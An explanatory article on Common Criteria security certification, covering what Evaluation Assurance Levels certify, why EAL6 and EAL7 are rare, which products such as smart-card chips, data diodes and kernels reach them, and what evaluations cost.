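# Why the highest security assurance levels are almost never reached

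## What does an assurance level certify?

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, from firewalls and databases to the chips in passports and bank cards. Agencies of twelve governments contributed to the 2022 version, including the US National Security Agency and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). A product that passes an evaluation receives a certificate, and many certificates carry an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL), a number from 1 to 7.

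An Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) grades the evidence about a product, not how secure the product is. Common Criteria (2022) defines assurance as "grounds for confidence" that a product meets its stated security requirements, and a higher EAL means more extensive grounds. The level doesn't measure how many requirements the product has or whether they are the ones a buyer needs.

### Who does what

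The vendor starts by writing a security target, which describes the product, lists the threats it should withstand, sets out assumptions about where people will use it, and states the vendor's claims as requirements. Functional requirements describe what the product does, such as encrypting stored files or locking out a user after too many failed logins. Assurance requirements describe the evidence, which consists of the documents the vendor must hand over and the checks the laboratory must carry out.

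An accredited laboratory then evaluates the product against the security target. Its staff read the design documents, repeat some of the vendor's tests, run their own, look for ways to break in, and record their verdicts in an evaluation technical report. From EAL4 upwards, the vendor must also supply the source code or, for a chip, the hardware drawings.

Finally, a certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Traditionally this has been a national agency, such as BSI in Germany or ANSSI in France. According to ANSSI (2025), its signature certifies that the specific product the vendor submitted meets the security characteristics defined for it, and that the evaluators followed the current rules with the required competence and impartiality. Canada's certifier, the Communications Security Establishment, requires in its list *Certified products* that a certificate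 always come with a certification report and the security target. Without them, a reader does not know what the laboratory checked.

The standard calls the thing being examined the target of evaluation. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a mixture, with or without the manuals, and may be only part of the product a customer buys. The certificate holds for that target in its evaluated configuration, meaning the version, hardware and settings that the laboratory examined. It also depends on the security target's assumptions. For example, security targets typically assume that administrators always follow the rules, so a product can pass even if a dishonest administrator could defeat it.

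A vendor can base its claims on a protection profile, which is a reusable set of requirements for one type of product, such as smart-card chips, network devices or printers. The requirements do not depend on how any one vendor builds the product. Buyers use profiles to specify what they want, and a vendor's security target can claim conformance to one. Some profiles let the vendor claim more, but under "exact conformance" the security target can contain only the profile's requirements. Many certificates name a profile but no EAL, including those for the office printers that make up much of the Canadian list.

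The standard's introduction warns that irrelevant security properties or unsuitable methods can lead to "meaningless evaluation results", and it advises buyers to check what the evaluation covered before relying on it.

### The seven levels and the plus sign

Each EAL is a fixed package of assurance requirements, which the standard sorts into classes and families. In a code such as ADV_SPM.1, ADV is the class (development), SPM is the family (security policy model) and 1 is the grade within that family. Going up a level means replacing some grades with higher ones or adding new families. The packages below come from the fifth part of the standard, Common Criteria (2022). ISO (2026) has since published a second edition of that part, which keeps the scale from EAL1 to EAL7.

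| Level | Official name | Main evidence at this level | Vulnerability testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | The laboratory tests the product against its documentation, if need be without the vendor's help | AVA_VAN.1: a search of public sources, plus penetration tests |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | The vendor supplies design information and its own test results | AVA_VAN.2: attackers with basic potential |
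| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Tests cover more of the product, and the vendor controls its development environment | AVA_VAN.2: basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | The vendor supplies a modular design and source code or hardware drawings | AVA_VAN.3: enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Design descriptions use a semi-formal notation, with fixed syntax and defined meanings but short of mathematics | AVA_VAN.4: moderate |
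| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | The vendor adds a formal security policy model and a simple, layered design | AVA_VAN.5: high |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Formal specification and high-level design, and the laboratory confirms all of the vendor's tests | AVA_VAN.5: high |

A security policy model is a mathematical statement of the rules a product enforces, and the product's design is shown to follow from it. For a device that joins two networks, one rule might be that no data travels from the secret network to the public one. EAL6 is the first level to require such a model. EAL7 extends the mathematical treatment to the specification and the design. The seL4 project, whose operating-system kernel has machine-checked proofs, points out that the last step, from design to code, can still be informal at EAL7.

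A plus sign after the level means that the vendor has either added a requirement from a family outside the package or met a higher grade in a family that the package already includes. The standard calls this augmentation. The plus sign doesn't show how much the vendor added. Often it stands for ALC_FLR, a family that none of the seven packages includes, which covers how the vendor handles flaws reported after release. The standard has no equivalent for falling short, so a vendor who misses one requirement of EAL6 cannot claim EAL6 with an exception.

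Two products in Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, the international list of certificates as of June 2024, illustrate the difference between depth of evidence and breadth of claims. The Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode, from the Dutch company Fox-IT, was certified at EAL7+. It does little more than let information pass in one direction only. Microsoft's SQL Server 2022, a database with many more functions, was certified at EAL4+ for one build and at EAL2+ for a build certified eight months later. The evidence for the diode was much deeper, but it supported a much narrower claim. The later SQL Server evaluation required less evidence than the earlier one, so the lower level does not imply that Microsoft weakened the database.

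### Resistance to attack has its own grade

AVA_VAN, the last column of the table, is the part of an EAL that comes closest to what most people mean by "secure". This family of requirements covers vulnerability analysis, in which the laboratory plays the attacker. Its five grades differ in how strong an attacker the product must withstand. The standard measures that strength as "attack potential", the effort needed to exploit a weakness. Attack potential depends on the attacker's expertise, resources and motivation, and on practical matters such as how long the attacker has access to the product.

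Because AVA_VAN is a family like any other, a vendor can add its strictest grade, AVA_VAN.5, to a lower level, and this is common. The Spanish mint, FNMT-RCM, certified version 4.0 of its electronic passport at EAL4+ with AVA_VAN.5 in April 2024. Several makers of data diodes chose the same combination. It also appears in European law, where a passage on EUR-Lex about the EU's digital identity wallets mentions EAL4 together with vulnerability analysis comparable to AVA_VAN.5 for the component that protects the user's keys.

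The Fort Fox diode allows an unusually direct comparison because the same two versions of it appear on the list twice. Singapore certified them in 2020 at EAL4+ with AVA_VAN.5, and the Netherlands certified them in 2023 at EAL7+ with the same grade for resistance to attack. For the second evaluation, Fox-IT added formal models, a more thorough account of the design, and tests that the laboratory confirmed in full. This extra material may well help evaluators find weaknesses, because they use the design documents to plan their attacks. But a buyer who wants to know how strong an attacker the laboratory considered should look at the AVA_VAN grade before the EAL.

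### One certificate line, word by word

Among the smart-card products on the same list is a Samsung entry that begins "S3D350A", ends "EAL6+ ASE_TSS.2" and carries the reference "ANSSI-CC-2024/15".

The certificate covers seven model numbers, the first of which is S3D350A. The version, S3D350A_20231028, appears in brackets after them, and the certificate does not cover a chip with the same model number but a different version. The reference means that ANSSI issued the certificate under Common Criteria in 2024, as number 15. It is valid for five years, from 21 May 2024 to 21 May 2029.

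EAL6 means that Samsung supplied everything in the sixth package, including a formal model of selected security policies, and that the laboratory tested the chip against attackers with high potential. The line omits AVA_VAN.5 because EAL6 already includes it.

The plus in this "EAL6+" refers to ASE_TSS.2. ASE is the class of requirements for the security target, and TSS stands for the summary specification, the part of the security target where the vendor explains how the product meets each requirement. Every level from EAL1 to EAL7 includes grade 1 of this family. At grade 2 the vendor must also explain how the product protects itself against interference, logical tampering and bypass. The plus therefore adds some explanation to a document and requires no additional testing.

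Newer European certificates are more explicit. One published by ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists the package as "EAL6 augmented by ASE_TSS.2" and separately states the AVA_VAN level (5), the laboratory (CEA-LETI) and the issuer (ANSSI). It also lists a second package, EAL5 with ten additions. According to the standard's tables, nine of the ten are steps from EAL5 to EAL6, and the tenth is ASE_TSS.2. The only EAL6 requirement missing is ADV_SPM.1, a formal mathematical model of the security policy. An October 2025 certificate for a security chip, also published by ENISA (2025), lists the same two packages.

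### Who accepts the certificate

Countries accept each other's certificates under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA). Some members issue certificates and others only accept them. Common Criteria India's *International Partners* calls the first group "authorizing" participants and the second "consuming" participants. The current version of the arrangement dates from September 2014 and, according to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, replaced one from May 2000.

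CCRA members recognise each other's certificates up to EAL2, with or without the flaw-handling requirements of ALC_FLR. They recognise certificates up to EAL4 only if the product conforms to a collaborative protection profile, which an international technical community develops with the endorsement of the CCRA's management committee. They treat a product with any other certificate at EAL3 or higher as if it had reached EAL2.

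The Samsung chip therefore counts as an EAL2 product under the CCRA. A buyer in Japan or the United States can still choose to give the French report full weight, but the arrangement does not oblige any government to do so. The members have not agreed to accept one another's findings on anything that distinguishes EAL6 and EAL7 from the levels below.

### What Europe changed in 2025

The European Union now has its own scheme, the EUCC, which still uses the Common Criteria standard but replaces the national schemes based on it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) set out the rules, which have applied since 27 February 2025. Evaluations already under way in the national schemes had another year to finish. According to *One Year of EUCC* (2026), by the security company atsec, those schemes could no longer issue new certificates from the start of March 2026.

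The regulation sorts certificates by AVA_VAN grade, not EAL. AVA_VAN.1 and 2 count as "substantial", and AVA_VAN.3, 4 and 5 as "high". An ordinary EAL4 product and an EAL7 data diode can therefore both be labelled "high", though the label must also give the AVA_VAN grade. Vendors cannot assess themselves at the "substantial" or "high" level.

The regulation limits which products can be certified at the two strictest grades, AVA_VAN.4 and 5. A product can qualify if it belongs to a technical domain for which evaluators have agreed common methods. As of January 2025 there were two such domains, one for smart cards and similar devices and one for hardware devices with security boxes. A product can also qualify through a listed protection profile, but the only profiles on that list covered equipment for signing documents remotely. Anything else, including a new kind of device, needs an exception.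 The certification body must justify the exception to the national authority, propose an evaluation method, and wait for approval before it issues a certificate. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) has since amended the scheme's definitions and its provisions on product series, on keeping certificates up to date and on evaluation documents.

Private companies can now also issue certificates if they have accreditation and, for the "high" level, authorisation from the national authority. For example, atsec is authorised up to AVA_VAN.4. Certifiers working at "high" must be peer-reviewed at least every five years. Certificates normally last no more than five years, and vendors must commit to selling under the certificate only products strictly identical to the one the laboratory evaluated.

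Within the EU, the EUCC is now the only Common Criteria scheme with mutual recognition, and its certificates are valid in all member states at every grade. A country outside the EU must conclude an agreement with the Union before the Union will recognise certificates the country issues under the scheme's rules. For "high" certificates, the country also needs a public authority with powers equivalent to those of a European one, and the agreement must set up joint peer reviews. According to *EUCC*, ENISA's guide to the scheme, for now CCRA members outside the EU continue to recognise certificates from Europe's public certifiers, while certificates from private certifiers need additional oversight by the national authority, case by case. ENISA describes this as a short-term solution and acknowledges that full mutual recognition needs more work. A European certificate that carries the CCRA mark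 is also subject to the CCRA's ceiling, so the EUCC has not yet improved the recognition of EAL6 or EAL7 outside Europe.

### Four words for tampering

The security of a hardware device depends in large part on what happens when someone with tools gets hold of it. Four similar terms describe quite different outcomes.

A *tamper-resistant* device is hard to open or alter. The maker of a smart-card chip may cover the circuits with a fine metal mesh and encrypt the memory, so that an attacker needs time, skill and expensive equipment. A *tamper-evident* device shows afterwards that someone has altered it, like an electricity meter with a seal over the screws. The seal doesn't prevent tampering, and it helps only if an inspector checks it and can tell a real seal from a forged one. A *tamper-responding* device detects an attack and reacts, normally by erasing its secrets. The hardware security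 modules that store banks' cryptographic keys work this way. Their sensors must keep running when the power is off, so they usually have a battery inside the case. One product can combine all three properties.

No Common Criteria grade certifies that a device is *tamper-proof*, meaning that nobody can alter it at all. AVA_VAN.5 comes closest, but it certifies resistance only to attackers up to a stated strength. The standard uses the term "residual vulnerability" for a weakness that the attackers the vendor expects can't exploit but a stronger one could. A chip can have residual vulnerabilities and still earn its certificate, and in some cases the laboratory will have found them.

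## How rare are the top two levels, and which products reach them?

Roughly one product a year reaches EAL7, and those products are small. But certifiers issue dozens of EAL6 certificates a year, mostly for the secure chips in bank cards, passports and phones. Makers of other products seldom go above EAL4.

### The count for 2024

The fullest count comes from *CC Statistics 2024* by jtsec, a Spanish evaluation laboratory. jtsec's program reads the international Common Criteria list and the websites of the national certification bodies, extracts details from the certificates and reports, and merges duplicates. It found 382 products certified in 2024, of which only 356 were on the international list.

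| Level | Certificates in 2024 | Share of 2024 | Share of 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 to EAL3 | 48 | 13% | 20% |
| EAL4 | 61 | 16% | 21% |
| EAL5 | 75 | 20% | 18% |
| EAL6 | 49 | 13% | 9% |
| EAL7 | 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Protection profile, no EAL | 148 | 39% | 32% |

The EAL7 share for 2020 to 2024 represents six products out of almost 2,000.

EAL6 has been growing. jtsec's percentages imply some 30 to 35 EAL6 certificates a year from 2020 to 2023, against 49 in 2024.

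jtsec calls everything from EAL4 upwards "high assurance", which puts about half of the 2024 certificates in that class. Nearly three-quarters of that half are at EAL4 or EAL5, so the phrase says little about the top two levels.

The number of certificates is also an imperfect measure of the number of products. jtsec counts a product under every level at which it holds a certificate, and it counts renewals as well as new products. The Dutch certifier withheld the details of three certificates in 2024, and jtsec left them out. These problems could change the EAL6 total by a few, but EAL7 certificates, at one a year, would still be rare.

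The Netherlands and Germany each issued 17 of the 49 EAL6 certificates of 2024, and France issued the other 15. The Netherlands also issued the year's only EAL7 certificate. The United States issued 73 certificates, almost as many as France, but all were for conformance to a protection profile, with no EAL. So were 31 of Canada's 33. An American company that wants a high EAL therefore goes abroad. Qualcomm, for example, took the security processor inside its Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 phone chip to the Dutch scheme, which certified it at EAL5+ in April 2024.

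### What is known about 2025 and 2026

Speakers at the International Common Criteria Conference in Rome presented newer statistics on 29 September 2026, using data from the same program. According to the abstract of ICCC's *2026 CC Statistics Report* (2026), they aimed to show whether the new European scheme, the EUCC, had changed the number of certificates or moved them between regions. The abstract gives no figures, so 2024 is the last year with a readily available breakdown by level.

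France certified a smart-card component from Thales at EAL7 on 16 February 2026, according to sec-certs' *MultiApp V5.1 Java Card Virtual Machine* (sec-certs is an open database that researchers fill automatically from certification documents). Three days later, Germany's BSI (2026) certified a data diode from the Danish company Arbit Cyber Defence Systems at EAL7+. France also certified an older version of the Thales component in 2026. If that certificate is also at EAL7, at least three certificates at EAL7 or higher have been issued this year.

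That is above the average, but the Arbit certificate renews one from 2021 for the same version of the same device, and BSI reused results from the first evaluation. The number of distinct products at EAL7 therefore grows more slowly than the number of certificates.

sec-certs' *Common Criteria* database had 6,995 records in a September 2026 snapshot. None of its twenty certificates dated between 14 May and 1 June 2026 is at EAL6 or EAL7. This sample can't show whether EAL6 has declined, because it covers only two and a half weeks and eleven of the twenty certificates are for variants of CombICAO, one French company's application for passports and identity cards.

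The switch to the EUCC makes counting harder because the sec-certs database also keeps a separate list for the new scheme. By June 2026 that list held 36 certificates, while the numbers on French EUCC certificates in the main list had already reached 49. The separate list is probably incomplete, so counting from it alone may give too low a figure.

### EAL6 belongs to smart cards

The table below shows the contrast between product types. It is based on a count of entries on the official Common Criteria list of June 2024, which includes only certificates still valid at that time. For smart cards, it covers only the seventeen entries at the top of the category, dated from early April to late May 2024.

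| Category | Certificates | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 14 | EAL3+ |
| Boundary protection, such as firewalls and data diodes | 37 | EAL7+ for two data diodes, EAL4+ for everything else |
| Data protection, such as disk encryption and erasure | 52 | EAL4+ |
| Databases | 12 | EAL4+ |
| Attack detection | 7 | EAL4+ |
| Chips and smart cards (newest seventeen) | 17 | EAL6+ |

None of the 122 certificates in the first five categories is at EAL5 or EAL6. Of the seventeen smart card certificates, five are at EAL6+, eight at EAL5+ and four at EAL4+. Chips and smart cards account for 32.8% of all certificates, more than any other type, according to the statistics section of sec-certs' *Common Criteria*.

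Even there, not every product reaches EAL6. In 2024, 80 products used the protection profile that chip makers share, so at least 31 of them must have been certified below EAL6. For example, in one week of May 2024, France certified one Samsung chip family at EAL6+ and three others at EAL5+. All four had to withstand attackers of the same strength, because Samsung added AVA_VAN.5 to the EAL5 packages.

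### Why these chips get there

A smart-card chip is small and has few functions. It stores keys, performs cryptography and controls access to its memory. The evaluation can also leave out everything that later runs on the chip. In a typical case, Germany certified an Infineon security controller at EAL6+ on 17 February 2026. According to sec-certs' *IFX_CCI_00007Ah/8Fh A11, R11, M11 with optional Crypto Suite*, the evaluated target consists of the controller, its firmware, an optional cryptographic library and the user guidance. The card maker adds the operating system and applications afterwards.

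Manufacturers sell these chips in very large numbers, which spreads the cost of one evaluation, and they can reuse that evaluation. A company that builds a passport or payment card on a certified chip relies on the chip's certificate and evaluates only what it has added, so one EAL6 certificate can support dozens of later ones. Because attack methods improve, BSI advises vendors whose results feed into later evaluations to have the product reassessed regularly, for example every year.

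The chip makers also share a protection profile, a common description of threats and requirements, but it does not require EAL6. The 2014 version, as listed in sec-certs' *Security IC Platform Protection Profile with Augmentation Packages*, requires EAL4 with two additions, the more important being AVA_VAN.5. Its successor, certified by BSI (2026), still requires an augmented EAL4. Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales wrote and sponsored the new version, and their industry association issued it, according to Eurosmart's *BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026 and BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026* (2026).

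A maker who conforms to the profile has therefore already accepted the hardest attack testing in Common Criteria. Moving to EAL6 requires more design evidence but no harder attack testing. EAL6 is a much smaller step for a chip that must meet AVA_VAN.5 anyway than for a firewall at EAL4 with AVA_VAN.3.

Much of the remaining pressure comes from buyers. Governments that issue passports and banks that issue cards want certified chips, and the market has few suppliers. NXP, Samsung, STMicroelectronics, Infineon and Thales together obtained 128 of the 382 certificates in 2024. A maker that offers only EAL5 is at a disadvantage in a tender when its main rivals all offer EAL6. This part of the explanation is inferred from the numbers, since the shared profile's minimum is lower than EAL6.

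Recognition rules also help smart cards. Under the older European agreement, SOGIS-MRA, members generally accepted one another's certificates only up to EAL4, except in two technical domains, one of which is smart cards. Germany could therefore recognise a French EAL6 certificate for a chip at that level. For the Arbit diode, which BSI certified at EAL7, other members need recognise only the EAL4 components, according to BSI's report. Few vendors outside the two domains had anything to gain abroad from certifying above EAL4.

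### Data diodes at EAL7

The best-known EAL7 products are data diodes, which are one-way links between networks. An operator might use one to send logs out of a nuclear plant's control system without giving anyone outside a path in, or to bring files into a classified network without letting anything leak out.

The Arbit diode shows how little an EAL7 target can contain. It is a plug-in module about the size of a finger. An optical fibre from the sending network enters on one side, a photodiode converts the light into an electrical signal, and the signal leaves on the other side towards the receiving network. The input side has a light receiver but no light source, so the module cannot send anything back. According to BSI's report, the device implements "no logical behaviour". It has no configuration interface, returns no values and produces no error messages.

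The security target, Arbit Cyber Defence Systems' *Arbit Data Diode 10GbE Security Target Lite* (2025), is fifteen pages long. It names a single threat, which is that information from the receiving network escapes through the input port. Two functional requirements cover it. The attackers can be on either network and have "high motivation and capabilities", but the document also makes three assumptions:

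- The person who installs the module is well trained in preventing signal leakage and follows the instructions.
- The module and its connections have protection against unauthorised access and against any mechanical, electrical, optical or radiation-based interference.
- The power supply stays at 3.3 volts, within 5%.

The certificate therefore gives no assurance against an attacker with physical access to the module. It also doesn't cover the two servers that normally sit on either side of the diode or the communication software that Arbit offers for them. The customer must receive the sealed module in person, with a paper copy of the installation guide. The security policy requires that data not flow backwards, but it doesn't guarantee that data will arrive.

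Fox-IT's Fort Fox diode enforces the same one-way rule. Its current certificate covers hardware versions FFHDD3_1 and FFHDD3_10, and Fox-IT added the strictest grade of flaw handling (ALC_FLR.3) to the EAL7 package. An older model, the FFHDD2+, held a Dutch certificate from June 2010 to September 2019, according to sec-certs. A report excerpt in sec-certs shows that the testers of that model considered several possible attacks and left one out of scope because the security target made the customer's environment responsible for preventing it. The security argument for the Fort Fox, like the one for the Arbit, therefore relies partly on the customer's precautions.

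A data diode is simple enough to reach EAL7, but most makers don't pursue it. The June 2024 list has more than a dozen certificates for diodes and similar one-way gateways. Apart from the Fort Fox and the Arbit, nearly all are at EAL4+, usually with AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5, and one is at EAL1. The Fort Fox and the Arbit rank higher because their makers chose to pay for more formal work.

Some customers want EAL7 certification. In April 2026 the Danish Defence Intelligence Service cleared three variants of the Arbit diode for classified systems, up to the Danish and NATO top-secret levels. Its *Approval of Data Diode 10GbE, Standard, Core and Ruggedized variants* (2026) includes the EAL7 certificate and BSI's report as appendices.

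After the first certificate for its data diode, which ran from April 2021, Arbit Cyber Defence Systems advertised the diode in *Arbit Data Diode is EAL7+ by TÜViT* as one of only two products in the world listed at EAL7+. The claim depends on counting only EAL7+ products, which leaves out ProvenCore, an operating system that had held a plain EAL7 certificate since 2019. The plus on Arbit's certificate adds only ALC_FLR.1, the lowest grade of flaw handling.

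### A virtual machine inside a smart card

Java Card is a reduced version of the Java programming language for smart cards. Banks, governments and card makers use it to write small programs called applets. A card may hold several, such as one for payments and another for digital signatures. The virtual machine is the software on the card that runs the applets and keeps them from reading each other's data.

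In February 2026, Thales obtained a French EAL7 certificate for the virtual machine of its MultiApp V5.1 product after an evaluation by the laboratory CEA-Leti. The certificate covers four configurations and runs until February 2031. In at least two of the configurations, the card contains biometric features that fall outside the target of evaluation.

The formal security policy model, the mathematical core of the certificate, covers less than the whole virtual machine. Thales limited it to the opcodes, the individual instructions that the virtual machine executes while an applet runs. Its security target lists what the model leaves out:

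- The commands that install and delete applets are outside the model.
- The card builds its registry of applets during loading, so the creation of that registry is outside too. The proof does establish that the registry stays unchanged while applets run.
- Choosing which applet to start happens before the virtual machine begins work, and the model does not cover it.
- The model also omits a rule about temporary data that the card must erase when it switches to another applet, because applets can create such data only through a programming interface that lies outside the model.

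The model leaves out the loading commands, which bring new code onto the card, so no proof covers them. The laboratory may well have attacked them during the required AVA_VAN.5 testing. The security target also assumes, as is common in Java Card evaluations, that someone verifies each applet's code before it runs. The EAL7 evidence is therefore about what happens to properly verified code once it is on the card.

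Thales had one component of a larger product certified at EAL7. It holds a separate 2025 certificate for the product's larger Java Card system, and the security target refers to another certificate for the underlying chip.

### ProvenCore, an operating system at EAL7

ProvenCore is a small operating system from the French company Prove & Run, now called ProvenRun. It is meant to run security functions in isolation from a device's main software. France certified version 1.0 at EAL7 on 29 May 2019, after an evaluation by the laboratory Trusted Labs.

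The one-page certificate for ProvenCore (ANSSI, 2019) gives the product's name and version, the developer, the laboratory and the level, and refers to a separate certification report for the details. It does not name a processor or list the product's functions. ProvenRun says the evaluation used an Arm-based platform. The company describes ProvenCore as the first operating system of its kind to reach EAL7 and still lists the certificate among its credentials.

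In 2022 the company went on to complete an evaluation of ProvenCore at EAL5+ on RISC-V, a different type of processor, but did not ask ANSSI for a certificate. It presents the result as evidence that ProvenCore can move between processors. Since no certification body issued a certificate, customers have no official report to check that claim against.

ProvenRun is now seeking EAL5+ again, this time with AVA_VAN.5, for a hardware security module called ProvenHSM. It is also pursuing Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules. The new target of evaluation includes applications as well as the operating system, and the company wants other software vendors to build their own evaluations on it.

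EAL7 and the planned package both include AVA_VAN.5, so ProvenRun would keep the same level of attack testing. It would give up part of the formal evidence and gain a certificate that covers more of what a customer buys.

### Two kernels at EAL6

Two kernels from outside the smart-card industry have reached EAL6. A kernel is the core of an operating system. It allocates memory and processor time and keeps programs separate.

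Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178B is a separation kernel for aircraft and military systems, built to keep programs of different sensitivity apart on one computer. The US scheme certified it at EAL6+ in 2008, before American certifiers settled on protection profiles without an EAL. The evaluation covered one version of the kernel together with a particular circuit board and its PowerPC 750CXe processor. It followed a US government protection profile for separation kernels, which assumes the owner gives the computer physical protection that matches the value of the data.

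Huawei's HongMeng kernel is more recent and runs alongside Android in the company's Mate and P phones, in the protected area of the processor. In its security target, Huawei (2023) claims EAL6 with ALC_FLR.1 for one version of the kernel on one processor, the Kirin 9000, and names the Dutch scheme and the laboratory Brightsight.

The target is software only. It includes memory management, scheduling, communication between processes, a system of access permissions, and drivers for the timer and the interrupt controller. It excludes the hardware, the boot software and Arm's trusted firmware. It also excludes the file system and most device drivers, which run as ordinary programs on top of the kernel.

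Huawei lists two threats. In one, an attacker reads or changes data without permission, and in the other, an attacker occupies the processor so that other programs cannot run. The document considers only software attacks. The phone maker must deal with all others, and the assumptions spell out what that involves:

- The boot software must start the kernel in a secure state, and nothing outside the kernel may read or alter its memory or the processor.
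- The phone must flush the processor's cache before and after each relevant operation, which closes a common side channel.
- The memory must have its protection against Rowhammer switched on. Rowhammer is an attack in which a program reads the same memory rows so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip.
- Software must have no access to power measurements or to the scaling of the processor's frequency, both of which attackers have used to extract secrets.

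Huawei further limits the result by assuming that only trusted processes, chosen before the phone reaches its user, may use the kernel's services directly, even though the main threat in the document is a process that tries to access data it shouldn't. The kernel's isolation still matters if a trusted process has a flaw, but Huawei's assumptions exclude the case where a user installs a hostile program that calls the kernel directly.

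### A narrow boundary

These products have little in common technically, but their makers all drew the line around a small part of a larger system.

| Product | Level | Inside the boundary | Outside it, or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbit data diode | EAL7+ | One hardware module without software | Servers on either side, physical protection, correct installation |
| Thales MultiApp V5.1 virtual machine | EAL7 | Formal model of instruction execution | Model omits loading and deletion of applets |
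| ProvenCore 1.0 | EAL7 | An operating system, on an Arm platform according to its maker | Not stated on the certificate |
| INTEGRITY-178B | EAL6+ | Kernel, one circuit board and one processor | Physical protection by the owner |
| HongMeng kernel | EAL6+ | Kernel software for one processor | Hardware, boot software, most drivers, all hardware attacks |
| Infineon security controller | EAL6+ | Chip, firmware, optional cryptographic library | Operating system and applications |

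Even these products differ in how much security functionality they claim. The Arbit security target has two functional requirements and the HongMeng one has 28, counting each use of a requirement separately. Of these two products, only the Arbit device reached EAL7.

The same trade-off appears when vendors stack products. On the June 2024 list, several bare chips and one NXP card operating system are at EAL6+. A suite of NXP passport and identity applications, running on such an operating system, is at EAL5+, and the Spanish mint's passport is at EAL4+. Each layer adds functions and code, and the level tends to fall as the certified product gets closer to a finished passport. All of these certificates include AVA_VAN.5, so only the depth of the design evidence decreases.

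The value of a narrow certificate depends on where the certified part sits in the larger system. If a data diode remains the only connection between two networks, all traffic between them passes through it, so strong evidence about the diode supports a claim about the whole network. A kernel controls the programs above it but depends on the processor and boot software below it. Huawei placed both outside the HongMeng evaluation, so the kernel's EAL6 certificate cannot support a comparable claim about the phone.

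## What do the top levels demand, and why do most developers stop below them?

Once a vendor has drawn a boundary around part of a product, it must produce evidence for everything inside. The amount of evidence grows unevenly. Going by the tables in Common Criteria, a vendor must add or raise seven requirements to get from EAL4 to EAL5, ten to get from EAL5 to EAL6, and five to get from EAL6 to EAL7. The main ones are these:

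| Evidence | EAL4 | EAL5 | EAL6 | EAL7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional specification (ADV_FSP) | Complete, in prose | Semi-formal, with all error messages | As EAL5 | Adds a formal specification |
| Design (ADV_TDS) | Modular | Semi-formal, modular | Complete and semi-formal | Adds a formal high-level design |
| Security policy model (ADV_SPM) | None | None | Formal | Formal |
| Link from design to code (ADV_IMP) | Sample of the code | Sample | All of the code | All |
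| Internal structure (ADV_INT) | No requirement | Well structured | Minimally complex | As EAL6 |
| Depth of the vendor's tests (ATE_DPT) | Basic design | Each module | Each module | Down to the code |
| Vendor's tests that the laboratory repeats (ATE_IND) | Sample | Sample | Sample | All |
| Version control (ALC_CMS) | Product, documents and flaw reports | Adds development tools | As EAL5 | As EAL5 |
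| Coding standards (ALC_TAT) | No requirement | Vendor's own code | Adds code from suppliers | As EAL6 |
| Security of development sites (ALC_DVS) | Vendor describes its measures | As EAL4 | Vendor justifies that they are sufficient | As EAL6 |

Vulnerability testing also becomes harder up to EAL6 and then stays the same.

### One function at four levels

Suppose a kernel has a call that programs use to request a block of memory. At EAL4 the vendor describes in ordinary prose what the call accepts, what it does and which errors it returns. The vendor also names the modules that implement the call and provides the source code.

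At EAL5, the vendor rewrites the description in a notation with fixed meaning, such as a table of states and permitted transitions, and tests each module that carries out the call.

At EAL6 the vendor writes a security rule in mathematics, for example that no program ever receives a block that still holds another program's data. The vendor then proves that the operations in the model cannot break the rule, and links every part of the kernel's security code to the design.

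At EAL7 the vendor writes a formal specification of the call and proves that it agrees with the high-level design. The vendor must test down to the level of the code, and the laboratory repeats all of the tests. To show that the code matches the design, the vendor can still use an argument written for human readers instead of a formal proof.

Two EAL6 requirements are especially hard to meet late in a product's life. The vendor must show that the internals are no more complex than necessary, which usually means designing for simplicity from the start. The vendor must also meet rules on suppliers, which is difficult with outside code such as open-source libraries because the vendor has little control over how their developers worked.

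The Common Criteria standard describes EAL4 as the highest level to which a vendor is likely to find it economical to retrofit an existing product line. It expects a vendor who wants EAL5 to have planned for it, although it estimates that the extra cost over rigorous commercial development is not large. EAL6 is for high-risk situations where the value of what the product protects justifies the expense, and EAL7 is in practice for products with a narrow function that can be analysed mathematically.

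### What an evaluation costs

Published figures for the cost and time of evaluation are fairly plentiful up to EAL4 and very scarce above it. The main official source is *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. It gives sample costs and times that auditors collected from American laboratories for EAL2 to EAL4. *Common Criteria Evaluations*, a set of undated lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, gives a higher upper limit for EAL4. *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimated average for all Common Criteria certifications. The shortest time comes from a laboratory's advertisement, CCLab's *Common Criteria EAL4+ evaluation within 4 months*.

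In 2009, industry expected to pay about $1,000 per line of code for EAL6, or $8.7 million for a kernel the size of seL4, according to a rule of thumb reported in *Proof Statistics* by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. The group cites the figure to argue that its own proofs gave more assurance for less money, so it had a reason to prefer a high estimate. Vendors have published little or nothing comparable for EAL7.

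| Source | Level | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2006 | EAL2 to EAL4 | Up to about $350,000 | Up to about 25 months |
| University of Texas at Austin, undated | EAL2 | $100,000 to $170,000 | 4 to 6 months |
| University of Texas at Austin, undated | EAL4 | $300,000 to $750,000 | 1 to 2 years |
| Sun and colleagues, 2022 | Average, level not stated | $250,000 | 6 months to 1 year |
| CCLab, 2025 or later | EAL4+ | Not stated | From 4 months |
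| Trustworthy Systems, 2009 | EAL6 | $1,000 per line of code | Not stated |

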